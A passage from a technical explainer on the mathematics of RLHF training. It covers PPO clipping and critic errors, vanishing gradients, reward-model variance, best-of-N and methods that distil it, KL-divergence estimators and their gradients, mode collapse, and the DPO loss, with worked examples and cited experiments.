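where clip keeps ρ within the stated range. If δ is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, the incentive to raise the probability disappears once ρ passes 1.2. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower it disappears below 0.8. When an earlier step has moved a probability in the wrong direction, the minimum leaves the gradient at full strength, so later steps can undo the mistake.

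### Critic errors, stale samples and shared weights

PPO gets its baseline from the critic, a network that is still being trained. A poor estimate of a prompt's expected score only adds noise to the gradient. But PPO usually also replaces part of the final score with the critic's estimates at later tokens, and then the critic's errors bias the gradient. This is done to reduce variance, which matters greatly for a robot that starts with random movements but less for a pretrained language model, which already writes sensible text. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that simpler methods without a critic outperform PPO.

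Reusing a batch causes another error because, after the first step, the samples come from an older version of the policy. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the difference between PPO's gradient and the true one is at most a constant times the distance between the old and new policies, divided by δ. The difference is zero at the start of each round, and the bound loosens as the policy moves away from the one that generated the samples. Developers accept this error because generating text is the slowest part of training.

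Best-of-N also treats each prompt separately, while a weight update made for one prompt changes the answers to others. If several highly rated answers are long, the network may learn to write long answers to every prompt. Training can also raise the reward-model score without raising the qualities that selection would improve along with it. Suppose a response's score and its truthfulness both follow a standard bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5. On average, the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean in score and 1.62 above it in truthfulness. A network could reach the same average score by learning only features that raise the score and have no effect on truthfulness.

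The tilted distribution doesn't have this problem. At the same average score, it also raises truthfulness by 1.62, with a KL divergence of 5.25 nats, whereas shifting the score alone takes 7 nats. A policy that drifts further than necessary for its reward has therefore changed something it didn't need to change to reach that reward, and the extra drift can worsen qualities nobody measured.

### When the sampled rewards barely vary

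Suppose the two responses have rewards 1 and 0, and the model gives the good one with probability p. The gradient of the average reward with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the reward. It is close to zero both when the model almost always answers well, which is harmless, and when it almost always answers badly. Supervised training on the good response has a gradient of 1 − p, which is largest when the model almost always answers badly.

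The next table shows how long each method takes to raise the probability of the good response to 50%. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, for training with exact gradients and tiny steps.

| Starting probability | Policy gradient at the start | Supervised gradient at the start | Policy-gradient time | Supervised time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 108 | 5.6 |
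| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 10,017 | 10.2 |

Sampling makes this worse. If a good response has a starting probability of 0.01, four samples are all bad 96% of the time. Their scores are identical, so every advantage measured against the other samples is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Rewards that are too close together also make the gradient small. If two equally likely responses score 0.50 and 0.51, the gradient is only 0.0025.

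Razin and colleagues proved the general result in 2023. For any network that chooses tokens with a softmax, the standard way of turning its outputs into probabilities, the gradient for a prompt is at most

6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the response length and γ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so a prompt can have a tiny gradient however much room there is for improvement. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam don't solve this, because they rescale the update for the whole batch and the prompts with little variation still contribute almost nothing.

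They looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets contained many prompts whose rewards were low on average and barely varied between samples. In two of these, NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and ToTTo (describing tables), a prompt's initial reward spread correlated much more strongly with how much its reward changed under reinforcement learning (0.48 and 0.46) than under supervised training (0.05 and 0.16). Reinforcement learning also did worse relative to supervised training on datasets with more of these low-spread prompts.

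Poor exploration could have explained those results, since a model can't learn from good answers it never samples. To rule this out, the team built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could calculate the exact gradient without sampling. They first trained networks to spread their guesses over several labels for each example, then rewarded only one label. For some examples, the network had not learned to guess the rewarded label. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training learned them quickly.

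On NarrativeQA, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a training reward of 0.10, and raising the learning rate or sampling temperature, or adding a bonus for variety, didn't improve it. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.54. When the supervised stage was cut to 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the usual steps, the final reward was still 96% of what the full stage gave.

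This problem is milder in standard RLHF, which starts from a model that already follows instructions. The 2023 experiments used small models, and none of their rewards were learned from human feedback, but later work with larger models and reward models trained on preferences found a related problem.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. This suits best-of-N, which uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Policy gradients also depend on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to improve the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum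 time ten times longer. The paper also proves that, for a policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one.

Their main experiment used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of two kinds of preference pair: responses from the policy they were about to train, and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then put all scores on a common scale and used each reward model to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with RLOO.

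| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, scores squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, even training on ArmoRM itself was slower than training on one of its imperfect imitations. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy.

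These correlations come from a few reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, the imperfect reward models stopped improving the true reward sooner, and some runs could make it worse. Accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence. At a fixed β, squeezing the scores also moves the tilted distribution closer to the reference model, which can partly explain a slow gain, but the theorem also covers training with no KL penalty.

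A second experiment paired several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models, whose scores on RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model depended on the policy. The scores from the lowest-ranked reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the true reward. A reward model can therefore work well with best-of-N and poorly with RLHF on the same reference model, for reasons that a ranking benchmark can't measure.

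### How far trained policies fall short

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, observed that algorithms such as PPO seem to fall short of the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Gao and colleagues likewise found in 2023 that PPO drifts further from the initial model than best-of-N does for the same proxy score.

Comparing a PPO policy with best-of-N puts a lower bound on this gap. The tilted distribution has the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence. So if a PPO policy has a lower average reward than best-of-N at the same KL, it falls short of the tilted distribution by at least that difference. This reasoning doesn't apply to win rates, because RLHF doesn't optimize for win rate.

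Amini, Vieira and colleagues made both comparisons in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2025). They trained a GPT-2 model to continue film reviews, using a sentiment classifier's probability of "positive" as the reward, and varied the strength of regularisation for each method. Exact best-of-N had the highest average reward and win rate for a given KL divergence. They plotted it at the upper bound on its KL divergence, so its true result is slightly better than the plot shows. PPO therefore clearly fell short of its own optimum on this task.

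Part of the difference in win rate comes from the target. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) compared reward-model scores with the ranks of 100 responses to each of ten prompts. For a score to serve as a win rate, a response that beats 70% of the others should score 0.7. The average error was 0.22, and it varied widely between prompts. The paper corrects the scores by sampling responses from the reference model, finding the median score for each prompt and rescaling so that the median becomes 0.5. Under its formula, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.72 for a prompt whose median is 0.8, and 0.94 for one whose median is 0.3.

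They then ran ordinary PPO on the rescaled scores, with Google's PaLM 2 as the policy and a larger version as the judge. At a given KL divergence, this gave higher win rates than BoNBoN, which imitates best-of-N, and IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss. So PPO can achieve competitive win rates when its reward resembles a win rate.

### Training a network to imitate best-of-N

Best-of-N's advantage could come from its target or from sampling that target exactly. Training a network to imitate best-of-N helps separate these explanations, because the network is trained toward the same target but doesn't sample it exactly. Three groups have done this with different losses.

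The simplest method is supervised training on the winning responses. With unlimited data, it reproduces the best-of-N distribution exactly. In practice, Gui and colleagues found that it barely improved on the reference model, and Amini and colleagues also found a poor trade-off. Supervised training minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages over the target's responses and penalises the policy for missing any of them, so the policy spreads its probability widely. The training also makes no use of the N − 1 responses that lost.

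BoNBoN, the method Gui and colleagues devised, also uses the worst of the N responses. If a policy matches best-of-N exactly, the log probability ratio between the best and worst samples exceeds the reference model's by an average of

(N − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))

For N = 8 this is 18.15 nats. The main part of the loss is the squared difference between the policy's gap and this number. Like DPO's loss, that part can decrease while both responses become less probable. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses, so they added the supervised loss on the winner to keep its probability high.

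The BoNBoN experiments used Pythia-2.8B with N = 8, on dialogue and on summarising Reddit posts. The same public reward model was used to select responses and to evaluate the results. BoNBoN had a better trade-off between win rate and drift than DPO or IPO. At settings with similar win rates, DPO and IPO nearly doubled the average response length. In a dialogue comparison, BoNBoN's win rate was around 85%, while exact best-of-8 sampling wins 89% under the same reward model. The trained model therefore kept about nine-tenths of the improvement over the reference model's 50%, though the two policies may have differed in drift.

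Variational best-of-N (vBoN), from Amini and colleagues, minimises the backward KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own responses. This amounts to RLHF with β set by N and log u as the reward, where u is the response's reward quantile. They estimate u by comparing each response with a set of samples from the reference model, then train with PPO. Their estimates of u hardly changed after 200 samples. N appears only in the loss, so increasing it requires no more samples.

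The film-review experiment measured how often each trained method appeared on the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other trained policy beats on both reward and KL divergence.

| Method | Share of the front for win rate | Share of the front for average reward |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO on the raw reward | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

These shares count policies but don't measure how far apart the policies are. DPO also learned from six responses per prompt and BoNBoN from only two, which may partly explain BoNBoN's poor result. But vBoN and ordinary RLHF both used PPO, so the shape of the reward probably accounts for much of the difference between them. vBoN even had a larger share of the front for average reward, although only ordinary RLHF was trained to maximise it.

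Reward variance is a possible explanation. If scores never tie, the log of a response's quantile has a variance of exactly 1 under the reference model, for every prompt and every reward model. Ranking therefore ensures that no prompt has rewards that barely vary. But if all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, ranking magnifies meaningless differences between them.

Sessa and colleagues combined the forward and backward divergences in BOND, short for best-of-N distillation. In a news-summarisation experiment with a T5 model, weighting the two equally brought the policy close to best-of-N by both measures. Using the forward divergence alone led to lower reward quantiles. BOND also trains in stages. The best of two best-of-2 responses is a best-of-4 response, so a network can learn to imitate best-of-2 sampling from itself, then repeat the process with the updated network, reaching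 best-of-1,024 after ten rounds if each imitation were perfect.

The practical version, J-BOND, samples one response from the policy and two from an anchor, which is a slowly updated average of the policy's earlier weights. It trains the policy to imitate the better of the anchor's two responses, and it penalizes the policy's own response by log 16 only if that response scores below both of them. A median response has a one-in-four chance of scoring below both, so its average penalty is log 2, the same as under the ideal reward log u.

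On Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND reached higher rewards for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, at four values of β. It also beat a version of vBoN that used the same rough estimate of rank. Sessa and colleagues used each method's best checkpoint in their final tests. J-BOND scored 54.2% on a set of school mathematics problems, against 45.4% for REINFORCE, but in side-by-side judgements of their answers it led by only 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5.

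Each group found its own method best, and BoNBoN did much worse in the other groups' tests than in its own, so their rankings of one another's methods are weak evidence. But the results consistently show that a trained network can keep much of best-of-N's advantage, so a good part of that advantage comes from using ranks instead of raw scores. Exact best-of-N still beat trained imitations in Amini and colleagues' comparison, so exact sampling matters too.

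### The price and reach of best-of-N

Best-of-N pays for its accuracy at every query, and running the N generations in parallel saves time but not hardware. The drift grows far more slowly than the bill:

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 99.2% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

Each doubling of N adds at most 0.69 nats of drift. Reaching 30 nats would take about 3 × 10¹³ samples for each answer. Training has no such limit, so it can make larger improvements and also go much further wrong.

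Training a policy takes a lot of compute up front, but the trained policy then needs only one sample per query. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses per query, so if training uses ten million sampled responses, best-of-16 will have generated as many extra ones after about 670,000 queries. This leaves out the compute for weight updates, but even with that included, a popular chatbot would quickly reach the point where training uses less compute overall. Best-of-N uses less compute for a small number of difficult queries, or while developers are still changing the reward model.

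Neither method works well on prompts that the reference model almost always gets wrong. If a good response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, best-of-100 finds one only 1% of the time, and a 50% chance of finding one takes about 6,900 samples. In the two-response example, the policy-gradient time also grew roughly in proportion to one over the starting probability. Best-of-N has to repeat this computation for every query, while a network only has to be trained once.

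A trained network may also avoid some of the computation, because what it learns from easier prompts can transfer to hard ones through its shared weights, which is a useful effect of the interference between prompts. Supervised training on good answers is much faster than either method, as the earlier table showed, but someone has to supply those answers.

Developers can also train a policy and then use best-of-N to choose among its responses. When only the best of four responses reaches the user, occasional excellent answers help more than reliably decent ones, so the best policy differs from the one with the highest ordinary win rate. Balashankar and colleagues therefore trained PaLM 2 on a reward that rises steeply near the top of the ranking, proportional to e^(10u). When both the trained policy and the reference model used best-of-4, rescaling the rewards raised the trained policy's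 win rate on helpfulness by 8–12% over PPO on raw scores, and the steep reward did best.

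## What the KL penalty does during training

The tilted distribution is the optimum for an exact KL penalty, but training code can only estimate that penalty from sampled text. Some common ways of estimating it apply a different penalty from the one in the formula, and one applies no penalty. Even with correct code, a small β can leave a policy with almost no variety in its answers.

### Estimating KL divergence from samples

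A response's log probability ratio is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Lambert's example code samples a response from the policy, runs it through both models and subtracts the reference model's total log probability from the policy's. The average of this difference over many responses approximates the KL divergence. The estimate from a single response is noisy, and it is negative if the response is more likely under the reference model than under the policy, although the true KL divergence is never negative.

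Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators that are now standard. Let v be the reference model's probability of a sampled token divided by the policy's. Then

k1 = −log v

k2 = ½ · (log v)²

k3 = v − 1 − log v

The first estimator, k1, is the plain log ratio. The second is never negative but is slightly biased. The third adds v − 1 to k1, which cancels much of the noise without changing the average, because v averages exactly 1 over the policy's own samples.

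Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy now picks A 80% of the time. The true KL divergence is 0.193 nats.

| Estimator | Value if A is sampled | Value if B is sampled | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

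Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times that value, compared with 1.4 times for k2 and k3. At a true divergence of 0.5, k2 had a bias of 25%, while k3 was still unbiased and slightly less noisy than k2. A more recent method, from *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, reduces the noise by averaging over possible next tokens instead of using only the sampled one.

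### Unbiased estimates with the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, and the KL estimate usually goes in either the reward or the loss. RLHF with PPO subtracts it from the reward and treats it as a fixed number. GRPO, DeepSeek's variant of PPO that has no critic, adds it to the loss and differentiates it.

Changing the weights affects the average KL estimate through both the estimate for any given token and which tokens the policy samples. The full gradient is the sum of these two effects. Differentiating the estimate in the loss captures only the change in the estimate itself, and putting it in the reward captures only the change in sampling, so either placement alone is correct only if the missing part is zero.

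In the two-token example, let the policy's probability of A be σ(z). The true gradient of the KL divergence with respect to z is 0.222. Training moves against this gradient, so a positive value brings the policy back towards the reference model.

| Estimator | Average gradient in the loss | Average gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.222 |
| k2 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| k3 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

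With k1 in the loss, the average gradient is always zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model. With k2 in the loss, the average gradient is exactly right, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence. With k3 in the reward, the gradient in the example has the wrong sign. k3 is large for any token whose probability has changed a lot, in either direction. In the example it is largest for B, which the policy already produces too rarely, so the penalty makes B even rarer.

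GRPO's choice, k3 in the loss, gives the gradient of the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses. Without a reward, this would still lead back to the reference model. With one, the optimum has a different shape:

π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y))

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three responses from the start, with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the probabilities are 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57, while the tilted distribution has 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

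*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) traces these errors to several open-source projects and to the published pseudocode for GRPO. It also shows that losses computed token by token omit the part of the gradient that accounts for a token's effect on later divergence. For example, an unusual opening word can lead to text to which the two models assign very different probabilities, and a correct gradient penalizes the opening word for that divergence.

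How much this matters depends on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8B Llama 3 model on math problems. With k1 in the loss, the model drifted furthest for a given reward, whatever β was. But k3 in the loss did about as well as the correct gradient, probably because the two directions of KL divergence are nearly equal when drift is small. They then trained the 8B model to match a 70B one, so that the two distributions started far apart. There, k3 in the loss hardly reduced the KL divergence, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it and the full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster.

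In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested the KL estimators k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with four values of β. Several runs with k1 in the loss became unstable, and every run with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely. The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward performed better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Some of this advantage could come from a difference in penalty strength, because the same β may not restrain a policy equally under both estimators.

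Standard RLHF with PPO already correctly puts the log ratio in the reward, so gradient errors of this kind explain problems in newer recipes better than they explain the older gap between PPO and best-of-N.

### Three restraints that share a name

People use "KL control" for three different things:

| Restraint | What it compares the policy with | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The reference model | Fresh responses from the policy |
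| PPO's clipping | The policy at the start of the round | Tokens in the current batch |
| DPO's β | The reference model | The two responses in each training pair |

Clipping keeps individual updates small but doesn't limit their total. If a token's probability rises by a fifth in each of fifty rounds, the token ends up about 9,100 times as likely. The KL penalty opposes this accumulated change because the code penalizes each new sample for all the drift from the reference model.

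DPO never samples from the policy and never calculates a KL divergence. Its β only multiplies the gap between two log ratios. If a share p of annotators prefer one response, the loss for that pair is lowest when the gap equals

log(p/(1 − p)) / β

With 75% agreement and β = 0.1, the ideal gap is 11 nats. But many datasets have only one label per pair, which makes p equal to 1 and the ideal gap infinite. The loss then keeps falling as the gap widens, so the actual drift depends on the learning rate and length of training as well as β. The gap doesn't determine the KL divergence, because the loss contains no term for responses outside the training pairs.

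A reward model trained on single labels also tends towards extreme scores. But developers freeze it before training the policy, so its score gaps are finite and the KL-penalised objective has a definite optimum. That optimum depends on the scale of the scores, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. So with β = 0.1, the policy can drift a little in one PPO run and a lot in another, and this setting has no fixed equivalent in DPO. A fair comparison between the methods has to measure KL divergence on samples from each trained policy.

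### Resetting the reference model

The reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model that training started from, but Lambert notes that it can also be a checkpoint from earlier in reinforcement learning. Resetting the reference to such a checkpoint removes the penalty for any drift before it.

If every round reaches its optimum with the same rewards and the same β, each round multiplies the probabilities it starts from by exp(r/β) and renormalises them. After k rounds the policy is the tilted distribution for β/k, so ten rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. In the three-response example, the probability of the best response rises from 0.20 to 0.53 after one round, 0.80 after two and more than 0.9999 after ten. Repeated DPO compounds in the same way if each round uses a new reference model and reaches its ideal result.

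Logging only the KL divergence from the latest reference model makes this drift look small. In the example, the first round moves the policy 0.32 nats from the original model, and the second moves it 0.18 nats from where the first ended. The KL divergence from the original model is then 0.92 nats, nearly twice the sum of the two, which is possible because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

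Resetting the reference model is useful when a fixed one would limit further improvement. Shah and colleagues note, citing earlier work on asynchronous training, that regular resets can close the performance gap between runs with and without a KL penalty.

### Equally good answers and small reward gaps

The formula for the tilted distribution also determines how much variety the ideal policy keeps. Dividing the probabilities of two responses cancels Z and leaves

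π_tilt(y₁|x) / π_tilt(y₂|x) = ( π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) · exp( (r₁ − r₂)/β )

If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces two correct solutions to a problem, one nine times as often as the other. At the optimum, both solutions have gained probability from the wrong answers, but the ratio between them is still nine to one, whatever the value of β.

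Small differences in reward have a much larger effect. The next table shows the ideal probability of the better of two answers when its reward is only 0.1 higher.

| β | Better answer starts at 50% | Better answer starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 45.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 99.96% |
| 0.001 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that the loss of diversity is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³. Noise alone could easily make a reward model's scores for two equally good essays differ by 0.1.

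*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It offers a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every response that the reference model does. The mathematics is right, but the theorem allows a response to have a probability of 10⁻⁴³, which is too low for any user ever to see it.

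Best-of-N depends only on how the scores rank, so with two equally likely answers, best-of-16 returns the higher-scoring one 99.998% of the time even if it leads by a millionth of a point. It leaves more variety in open-ended writing, where many different responses score well, because it can make each one at most 16 times as likely as it was under the reference model. A quantilizer keeps the reference model's proportions among all the responses above its threshold. With DPO, the ideal policy keeps the original proportions of two good answers if annotators split evenly between them, but a single label turns the tie into a preference.

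### Diversity in trained models

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is the standard early study. Kirk and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model for summarisation and instruction following, with PPO at β = 0.05 for summarisation. To measure diversity, they sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and compared their wording, their meaning and how often they contradicted one another. RLHF generalised better to new kinds of input than supervised training, but its responses to any one prompt were much less diverse. The loss of diversity across different prompts was smaller and appeared only on some measures. They also evaluated best-of-16 to help separate the effects of the reward model from those of reinforcement learning, but their main conclusions about diversity concern RLHF and supervised training.

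Other early evidence was mixed. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described more collapse in a GPT-3 model with supervised fine-tuning than in a later one with RLHF. Those were different commercial models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* supports Kirk and colleagues' result with different tests, including one that asked simulated individuals to associate words with colours. Preference-trained models gave less varied answers than their base or instruction-tuned counterparts, and no model's answers were nearly as varied as people's.

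GX-Chen and colleagues tested their explanation by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two answers, usually 1, which the original model was already more likely to give.

The tilted distribution doesn't fully explain this. Equal rewards should have preserved the original ratio between 1s and 2s, so a complete collapse to 1 goes further than the tilted distribution would, unless the model hardly ever produced 2 to begin with. The runs that didn't settle on 1 are even harder to attribute to the tilted distribution, so the training process must have contributed.

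Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: two correct ones with probabilities of 9% and 1%, and a wrong one with 90%. Each has its own adjustable parameter, correct answers earn a reward of 1, and there is no KL penalty. Policy gradients raise each correct answer's parameter in proportion to its current probability, so the more likely one gains faster. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, the rarer answer has fallen from 10% of the correct responses to 0.4%. This happens even with exact gradients, and sampling noise can make the imbalance worse.

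A KL penalty opposes the imbalance, but only weakly once the policy almost never gives one of the answers. If the reference model is split evenly between two answers and the policy gives one of them 99% of the time, the gradient of the KL divergence is 0.045. At 99.99%, it is 0.0009. The gradient of the forward KL divergence is 0.49 at the first point and 0.50 at the second.

This difference may help settle a dispute about the direction of the penalty. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) blames collapse on the ordinary KL divergence, often called reverse KL, because minimising it tends to favour one cluster of good responses over covering them all. GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued that this happens when the policy is too inflexible to match its target. A flexible enough policy can match a varied target with either divergence, and a forward KL penalty also preserves the reference proportions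 when rewards are equal. Yet *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that the direction mattered in practice for a model that initially wrote database queries in five styles. After GRPO with a reverse KL penalty, most outputs were in one style, while a forward penalty preserved much more of the variety. Both results make sense if the ideal distributions are similar but the forward penalty does more to stop a style from disappearing during training. The forward penalty can do this reliably only if the code samples from the reference model, because a policy that no longer produces a style provides no samples of it. GX-Chen and colleagues found that a forward penalty alone was not enough in their experiments.

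Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the target. It picks the good response that the reference model finds most likely, z, and replaces the reward of every other good response y with

r(x, z) + β · log( π_ref(z|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

The bonus for rare responses exactly offsets the reference model's bias, so all good responses become equally likely at the optimum. With β = 0.1, a response one-ninth as likely as z under the reference model gets a bonus of 0.22. In many runs on the integer task, models trained with MARA produced 1 and 2 almost equally often without losing accuracy.

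On creative questions the benefit was less clear. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B averaged 4.01 distinct answers in ten attempts. Ordinary training with RLOO reduced this to 3.88, while MARA raised it to 4.14, or 4.62 with a forward KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward version stands out. MARA also raised the score from a separate reward model, but it didn't improve on ordinary training in a measure of semantic diversity. The small fall under RLOO suggests the collapse on the integer task is an extreme case.

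*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, with the KL penalty only counteracting it. This is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, in which a weaker penalty makes the target more concentrated. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, so that the ideal policy chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards. An answer with a reward of 0.9 would then be nearly as common as one with a reward of 1, which suits a search for varied ideas better than a task where small differences in quality matter.

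### When developers drop the penalty

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations use a KL penalty as of 2026. Most exceptions are in reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods* notes that DAPO, an open-source training recipe, removes the penalty.

RLHF uses the penalty mainly to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, though in practice the penalty may act much like early stopping. It is less necessary when the reward comes from a program that compares an answer with a known solution, because such a program makes fewer mistakes that a policy can exploit. The penalty also requires running the reference model on every sample, and a strong penalty can keep a weak model from improving. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that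 the penalty preserves diversity and helps generalisation if the base model is already capable, but holds back a weak one. In Shah and colleagues' stable runs, lower values of β gave better results.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows how much the trade-off varies between tasks. Its experiments on Qwen2.5-0.5B tested six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3, as well as an alternative that replays correct solutions from earlier in training. The table compares the strongest penalty with replay. Pass@8 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in eight attempts.

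| Task and method | Diversity score | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, KL penalty | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan, replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR, KL penalty | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR, replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

The initial policy already had a diversity score of 0.91 on PantryPlan, so the KL penalty preserved useful variety by keeping the trained policy close to it. On MathIR, the same penalty preserved a little more variety but prevented most of the accuracy improvement.

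Without the KL penalty, RLHF still has some restraint on how far the policy moves. PPO-style clipping limits each update, and Lambert summarises research suggesting that reinforcement learning on a policy's own samples tends to find good solutions close to where it started. But in DPO, setting β to zero makes the loss the same for every policy, so there is no gradient to train on.

These weaker restraints don't prevent a slow loss of variety. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, its single-attempt accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, most of the training effort went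 to problems that the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. Training only on problems where all eight attempts failed raised the 256-attempt score above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Stopping earlier or choosing problems more carefully can therefore protect variety without a stronger KL penalty.

Another reason to keep the penalty is that it can stabilise asynchronous training, in which one set of machines generates responses while another updates the weights. This saves time, but the responses come from older versions of the policy. On a number puzzle called Countdown, Shah and colleagues found that runs without a penalty became unstable. A penalty with β = 0.005 stabilised them, whether it used the k1 estimator in the reward or the k3 estimator in the loss, even though both give biased gradients on old samples.

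## What the DPO loss leaves undetermined

RLHF's KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes, so a response that becomes much more likely during training carries a cost even if no annotator ever saw it. The DPO loss has no such term. For each preference pair, it depends on a single number, the gap between two log ratios:

h = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

The loss is −log σ(β·h). Two policies with the same h have the same loss, whatever they do with the rest of their probability.

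Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.30, the rejected one 0.20 and all other responses a combined 0.50, and let β be 0.1. Before training, h is 0 and the loss is 0.693. The four policies in the next table all make the preferred response 75 times as likely as the rejected one, so they all have h = 3.91 and a loss of 0.517.

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | All others | KL divergence (nats) |
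|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.801 | 0.011 | 0.189 | 0.57 |
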